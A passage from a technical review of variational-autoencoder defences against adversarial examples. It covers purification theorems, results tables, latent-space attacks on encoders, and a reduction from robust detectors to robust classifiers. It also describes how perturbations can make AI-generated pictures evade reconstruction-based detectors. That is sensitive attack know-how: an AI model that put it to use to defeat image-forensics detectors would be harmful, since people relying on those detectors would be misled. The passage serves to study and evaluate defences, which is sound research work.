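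The method comes with a theorem, which assumes that a person would give the same label to every image within a distance τ of x, that the VAE reconstructs x with an error of κ, and that h always gives a code the label a person would give its decoded image. Under these assumptions, the classifier is right if the attack and the correction are each no larger than (τ − κ)/2 and the corrected image has a reconstruction error of at most κ. The proof adds up the distances. With τ = 0.3 and κ = 0.1, the attack, the correction and the reconstruction can each move the image by up to 0.1, so the decoded image is still within 0.3 of the original and looks like the right class.

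The theorem depends mainly on its assumption about h, which an attacker would try to break by looking for codes on which h and a person disagree. Training h and the decoder on the same codes encourages agreement but can't guarantee it. The theorem may also be vacuous for photographs under ℓ∞, since one badly blurred edge can make κ larger than τ.

The agreement seems to matter in practice. On MNIST, attacks that made h answer "2" also made the decoder draw something like a 2. The reconstruction then no longer matched the input, so purification had an error to correct. In a standard autoencoder with a classifier attached, the label changed while the reconstruction stayed normal. Yang, Xu and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR10 with a small network, using a BPDA attack that approximated purification with the identity. The standard autoencoder kept 0.7% accuracy and the VAE kept 47%.

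With a larger network, ResNet-50, the VAE defence had 57% accuracy under attack. This is close to the 58.5% that a small adversarially trained network reached under AutoAttack in the paper's comparison, but well below the 71% of the best such network. Purification also lowered accuracy on clean images from 95% to 85%, and the paper estimates that it makes classifying an image take about 100 times as much computation. On CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many training images per class, clean accuracy fell from 72% to 43%, and accuracy under BPDA was 17%.

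### Which results include the VAE

The table compares results under attacks on the classifier alone with results under attacks that include the purifier. It also includes HGD and APE-GAN, two earlier networks trained to remove adversarial noise, because Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested each under both kinds of attack. The CIFAR10 rows use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, except for PuVAE, where it is 0.06.

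| Defence | Data | Classifier-only attack | Attack including the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-VAE, as rebuilt | MNIST | 97% | 44% |
| Radio VAE | Simulated signals | 85% | None reported |
| PuVAE | CIFAR10 | 34–35% | None reported |
| HGD | CIFAR10 | 76% | 0% |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR10 | 59% | 0% |
| CD-VAE, clean training | CIFAR10 | 77% | None reported |
| CD-VAE, adversarial training | CIFAR10 | None reported | 41% |
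| VAE with classifier, ELBO purification | CIFAR10 | 63% | 57% |

HGD is the most useful comparison because its classifier-only score is within about a point of CD-VAE's, yet it has no robustness once the attacker uses HGD's gradients. CD-VAE could therefore score 77% with any level of real robustness, including none, and the same applies to the figures for PuVAE and the radio defence. CD-VAE's white-box figure comes from a different model, which was trained on attacks through the VAE.

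ELBO purification has the best result in the right-hand column, and its small drop from 63% to 57% is unusual. The comparison by Yang, Xu and colleagues includes purifiers that fell from 54% to 4% and from 85% to 34% when attackers took the purification into account. The researchers also tried an attack that rewards both a wrong label and a high ELBO, so that purification would leave the image unchanged, but it was weaker than BPDA.

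But BPDA also has a weakness against this defence, because it assumes that J, the matrix of derivatives of the purification step, is the identity. If purification worked perfectly, its output would not depend on the perturbation, and J would be zero. A real purifier removes only some perturbations, and BPDA has no direct way to find the ones that get through.

Diffusion-based purifiers had also withstood BPDA until Lee and Kim (2023) attacked them with gradients better suited to diffusion models. One purifier that had scored 71% under AutoAttack scored only 51% under their attack. Yang, Xu and colleagues do not report testing their own defence with a comparable attack, one that takes gradients through all 32 correction steps.

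## What limits any detector that relies on an encoder

Every VAE defence described so far except ABS gets its codes from an encoder. An encoder is a neural network, so an attacker can optimise a perturbation to change the code it produces, just as they can to change a classifier's label. A second limit applies to every detector, with or without a VAE, and comes from a theorem that a robust detector can in principle be turned into a robust classifier.

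### Moving a code to a chosen place

The standard attack on an encoder needs no class labels. To disguise a 7 as a 3, the attacker picks a real 3 as the target image x_t and minimises

$$r\big(q(z|x+\delta),\,q(z|x_t)\big)+\lambda\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

Here r measures how far apart two code distributions are, often by their KL divergence, and λ sets how strongly the attack penalises large changes. Tramèr and colleagues used the same strategy on GBZ's input features. If r reaches zero, a system that uses only the code cannot distinguish the attacked 7 from the real 3, so the attacker doesn't need to know the threshold.

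Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, motivated such attacks with an example from image compression. A sender and a receiver share a VAE and transmit only codes. The attacker gives the sender a picture of a kitten, and the receiver's decoder turns its code into a request for money. They tested the latent attack on a VAE-GAN, which is a VAE trained with an extra network that scores how realistic its output looks. They compared it with an attack that made the decoder's output match the target and one that made a classifier mislabel the code. On MNIST, the latent attack needed the smallest mean ℓ2 change, 2.96, compared with 3.68 for the output attack and 3.36 for the classifier attack. On SVHN, the decoder turned about 85 of 100 images into convincing zeros after the latent attack, but only about 5 after the output attack.

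The Gaussian mixture VAE also checks the reconstruction, so an attacker must do more than match codes. The classifier attack suggests a way to evade this check. It gave every MNIST image the target label, but the decoder often drew something other than the target digit. Kos and colleagues count this as a failure because they wanted to control the reconstruction. Someone trying to evade a reconstruction check would look for such a mismatch, with the wrong label but a reconstruction that still resembles the input.

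Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, measured how well different VAEs resist attack. They repeated each attack with 51 values of λ and plotted the change to the input against the remaining distance between the output and the target. The area under this curve gives a resistance score, where 100 means the attack failed completely. A simple VAE averaged 25 under latent attacks and 27 under attacks on the output. The most resistant version of DRAW, a recurrent VAE that generates an image in several steps, used 16 steps and averaged 95 under latent attacks but only 47 under attacks on the output, so testing only latent attacks would have made it look almost immune. On SVHN the two scores were 96 and 34.

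### Why small changes can move a code so far

Random noise of the same size as the attacks hardly changed the MNIST reconstructions in the tests by Kos and colleagues. Khan and Storkey (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, explain the difference between noise and an attack. Let J_μ and J_σ be the matrices of derivatives of the encoder's mean and standard deviation with respect to the pixels. For a small perturbation δ, the expected squared movement of the code is approximately

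$$\delta^{\top}G\,\delta,\qquad G=J_\mu^{\top}J_\mu+J_\sigma^{\top}J_\sigma .$$

For a given ℓ2 length, the perturbation that moves the code furthest points along the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue. In examples from MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a step in this direction left the image looking much the same but changed its reconstruction considerably.

With 784 pixels and an eight-dimensional code, G has at most 16 non-zero eigenvalues, because the mean and the standard deviation have eight components each. Random noise spreads over all 784 directions, and at least 768 of them have no first-order effect on the code. A perturbation in the most sensitive direction therefore moves the code at least √(784/16) = 7 times as far as typical noise of the same length.

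However, to evade a detector, an attacker has to move the code to a particular place, and the direction in which the code moves most may not lead there. For example, an encoder without noise might map two pixels, x₁ and x₂, to the code (4x₁ + 4x₂, x₁ − x₂). Brightening both pixels by about 0.07, an ℓ2 change of 0.1, moves the first coordinate by 0.57. Brightening one pixel and darkening the other by the same amount moves the second coordinate by only 0.14. If the wrong class lies 0.57 away along the second coordinate, the attacker needs a perturbation four times as large. A detector could therefore be robust despite a large top eigenvalue, if its codes are hard to move in the directions that affect the label and the suspicion score.

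Under the same approximation, a detector's check restricts the attacker very little. On MNIST, the two-latent-space detector tests eight numbers, the vulnerable code of the predicted class. Keeping that code's mean fixed to first order rules out only eight of the 784 directions and leaves 776 for changing the label. This doesn't prove that an attack exists within a given limit on perturbation size, because the perturbations that affect the robust codes most may be nearly the same ones that affect the vulnerable code. Adversarial training could make the two sets of perturbations more alike. The VAEs in the early attacks had no such training, so the perturbation sizes used against them don't indicate how large a perturbation an attack on Joe and colleagues' detector would need.

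### Hardening the encoder

Khan and Storkey argue that ordinary VAEs are vulnerable because their codes do not fill the prior evenly. A slight change to the image can move its code into an empty region, where training has not determined the decoder's output. Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) give a similar explanation in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*. If the encoder adds very little noise, nothing forces neighbouring codes to represent similar images, and the VAE can behave like a lookup table.

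Their remedy is to penalise dependence between the dimensions of the code, a technique that other researchers had developed to make codes easier to interpret. The β-TCVAE maximises

$$\mathrm{ELBO}-(\beta-1)\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big),$$

where q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole training set and β is greater than 1. The KL term, called the total correlation, is zero when the dimensions are independent. In practice, the penalty made the encoder noisier, so the codes of different images overlapped more. It also blurred reconstructions less than increasing the weight of the whole KL term in the ELBO.

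Willetts and colleagues' second model, the Seatbelt-VAE, applies the penalty to a VAE with several layers of codes, all of which feed the decoder. The penalty did not make a simpler layered model, whose decoder received only the lowest layer, any more robust. They suspect this is because the attacker had to control only that layer.

They tested whether the protection extends to other tasks by training small classifiers on the codes, then moving each image's code towards that of an image with a different label. Each cell below shows the accuracy before and after the attack.

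| Dataset | Ordinary VAE | β-TCVAE | Seatbelt-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 72% → 15% | 69% → 46% | 78% → 57% |
| CIFAR10 | 57% → 16% | 49% → 26% | 48% → 39% |

Regularisation clearly helps against this attack. But the attack used a single value of λ and did not use the classifier, so an attack aimed directly at the label might reduce accuracy further. On CIFAR10, the Seatbelt-VAE's clean accuracy is only 48%, which is too low for most uses.

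A smooth encoder suits a classifier or a purifier better than it suits the cluster-separation detector. That detector's encoder is trained to map a successfully attacked image to the origin and the clean original to its class centre, even though the two images differ by at most 0.03 in any pixel on CIFAR10. An encoder that does both has to change steeply between the two images, and latent attacks exploit steep changes.

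### Raising and lowering reconstruction error

A detector can also check the reconstruction, but an attacker can compute gradients through the decoder as well as the encoder. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked detectors of AI-generated pictures this way. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion produce a code and turn it into a picture with an autoencoder's decoder. The autoencoder can usually reproduce such a picture more accurately than it can reproduce a photograph, so the detectors flag pictures with a low reconstruction error as generated.

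To make a generated picture pass as a photograph, the attacker raises that error. With E for the encoder and D for the decoder, the stronger of the two attacks maximises

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x+\delta,\;D(E(x+\delta))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,$$

where LPIPS is a measure of visual difference computed from a neural network's internal features. In tests with 300 generated pictures, 100 photographs and three detectors, the AUC generally fell to 0.5 or below at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 or 4/255. Perturbations computed for one autoencoder also worked against others, and the attack survived JPEG compression.

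The result applies only in part to VAE detectors. Raising the reconstruction error is fairly easy, because the attacker can add any detail that the decoder cannot reproduce. Against the Gaussian mixture VAE, the attacker has to change the label while keeping the error low, which restricts the perturbation much more. The retest by Joe and colleagues provides evidence that this is possible, since their attacks on their reimplementation often succeeded. The result still implies that a reconstruction threshold is not secure merely because it doesn't use a trained classifier.

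One result from Demchenko and colleagues supports using a second signal. The most recent of the three detectors can also measure how well the generator's diffusion model removes noise from the picture's code. In a test on 100 pictures, this score became more reliable as the perturbation grew, and it weakened the attack. But the attack did not target the score, so the test does not show whether the two signals together would stop an adaptive attacker.

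### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Better encoders might overcome these weaknesses. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, by Florian Tramèr, proves a theorem about what would follow if they did. A detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it accepts x with the right label and, for every image within ε of x, either rejects it or labels it correctly. By the theorem, a detector that is robust on, say, 80% of images at distance ε yields a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust on at least 80% of images at distance ε/2.

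The classifier works as follows on a possibly attacked image x̂:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search for any image within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If no such image exists, guess.

To prove the theorem, suppose the detector is robust on x at ε, and the attacker has moved x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is right, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search must find something, since x itself is within reach and the detector accepts it. Whatever image x′ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

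$$\|x'-x\|\le\|x'-\hat x\|+\|\hat x-x\|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon .$$

The detector accepts x′, which lies within ε of x, so its label must be right.

Suppose images lie on a line, with a clean 7 at 0 and ε = 0.3. The detector labels images up to 0.1 as "7", rejects those from 0.1 to 0.3, and labels those beyond 0.32 as "3". The classifier searches within 0.15 of its input for an image the detector accepts. If an attacker moves the image to 0.15, the search covers 0 to 0.3 and finds only 7s. If the attacker moves it to 0.2, the search covers 0.05 to 0.35 and may return a 3. The classifier's guarantee therefore covers perturbations only up to 0.15, half the detector's budget.

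The reduction also works in the other direction. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, one can build a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting every input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. An attacked image at distance ε can't pass with a wrong label, because the midpoint between it and the original would have to have both labels. The factor of two also appears among certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven. One certified classifier reached 39% on CIFAR10 at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

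### What the theorem leaves open

Step 2 of the construction searches for an accepted image near x̂, which means solving an optimisation problem over a neural network, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a practical detector that is more robust than any practical classifier. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* argues that such a detector would still be surprising, because the construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and the evidence at the time suggested that robust classifiers needed more data rather than more computing power. Diffusion classifiers, which use a lot of computation at test time, may weaken this argument if their reported robustness holds up.

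The theorem also leaves open the possibility that detection has an advantage. A detector may be as robust to perturbations of 8/255 as a classifier is to perturbations of 4/255, which could be a large gain for a system in which rejecting inputs is acceptable. The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. It therefore does not cover attacks that paste a conspicuous patch onto the image, because their size is usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels changed, which does not obey that inequality.

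The reduction can expose implausible published claims, but a claim can pass this test and still be wrong. In a comparison of 14 detectors, the claims for 12 implied classifiers far more robust than the best then known. One CIFAR10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at half that budget, 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. The claim for the detector by Roth and colleagues passed because it implied a robust accuracy of 66% at 4/255, below the best classifier's 79%. However, Tramèr's team had already found an attack that this detector completely failed to detect.

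### The cluster-separation detector as an implied classifier

Joe and colleagues published enough numbers for the cluster-separation detector to undergo the same test. On CIFAR10, its accuracy on benign images is 0.84 and its threshold rejects 1% of them, so it accepts at least 83% of images with the right label. Untargeted PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 succeeds on 40% of those. The share on which the detector withstands the attack is therefore about

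$$(0.84-0.01)\times(1-0.40)=0.50 .$$

The paper formally defines the attack success ratio instead as the share of successes among all test images, which would give 0.83 − 0.40 = 0.43. The description of the experiments supports the higher figure.

If the 50% is right, the theorem yields a classifier with 50% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015, or 3.8/255. This is plausible, because existing classifiers already do better. In 2021, the best CIFAR10 classifier trained without external data had about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255. By 2024, the best adversarially trained network in the comparison by Yang, Xu and colleagues had 71% at 8/255, about twice the implied budget, without rejecting any inputs. Classifiers from 2025 and 2026 can only have raised the best result, unless stronger attacks have overturned these earlier results.

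The detector's claim at the larger budget of 0.06 also passes, because it implies a classifier less robust than one that already exists. An ASR-1 of 0.61 gives 32% robust accuracy with detection, which implies a classifier with 32% robust accuracy at 0.03. Mądry and colleagues' classifier had already achieved 47% at 0.031.

The same calculation for the other models in the 2020 tests shows how little separated them at 0.03.

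| Model with a 1% rejection threshold | Benign accuracy | ASR-1 | Robust accuracy with detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster separation | 84% | 0.40 | 50% |
| Ablation without the adversarial cluster | 87% | 0.55 | 39% |
| Mądry | 87% | 0.44 | 48% |
| TRADES | 83% | 0.40 | 49% |

The reverse construction shows how much better a detector might do. Applied to the 2021 classifier, it would give a detector with about 79% robust accuracy at 8/255, though the detector would be too slow to be practical. The accuracy claimed for the cluster-separation detector is not suspicious, but it is far below the theorem's limit.

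The detector's true robust accuracy may be lower than 50%, because PGD was not always the strongest attack. On CIFAR10 at a budget of 0.06 and a 5% false positive rate, MIM succeeded on 68% of images and PGD on 58%. Joe and colleagues report no MIM result at 0.03. If MIM's success rate were also ten percentage points higher than PGD's at that budget, the detector's robust accuracy would fall to about 42%.

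### Why the 2019 results cannot be checked this way

For a detector with separately published error rates, *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* uses a cautious bound:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\ge\;1-\text{false positives}-\text{missed attacks}-\text{errors on clean images}.$$

The false positive and missed attack rates must be measured at the same threshold. Joe and colleagues published no false positive rate for the two-latent-space detector. Their white-box success ratios use the benign average as the cut-off, which might reject 2% of benign images or 31%. On MNIST, CW succeeded 32% of the time against the model trained on MIM, and about 3% of clean images got a wrong label. The bound would be 63% if the cut-off rejects 2% of benign images and 34% if it rejects 31%.

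The CW attacks also had no distortion limit ε that could be halved. Joe and colleagues plotted how the success of other attacks varied with the ℓ∞ budget, but they used the same definition of success.

Even with a published false positive rate, the test would be of little use on MNIST. A detector at a perturbation budget of 0.5 would imply a classifier at 0.25, where the best classifier in the 2021 comparison kept 94% accuracy. The two-latent-space detector labels only 97% or 98% of clean digits correctly, so even a claim of perfect detection would imply accuracy at most four percentage points higher. Joe and colleagues selected the other two datasets, the five garments and the cat and dog faces, themselves, and neither has an established record for comparison.
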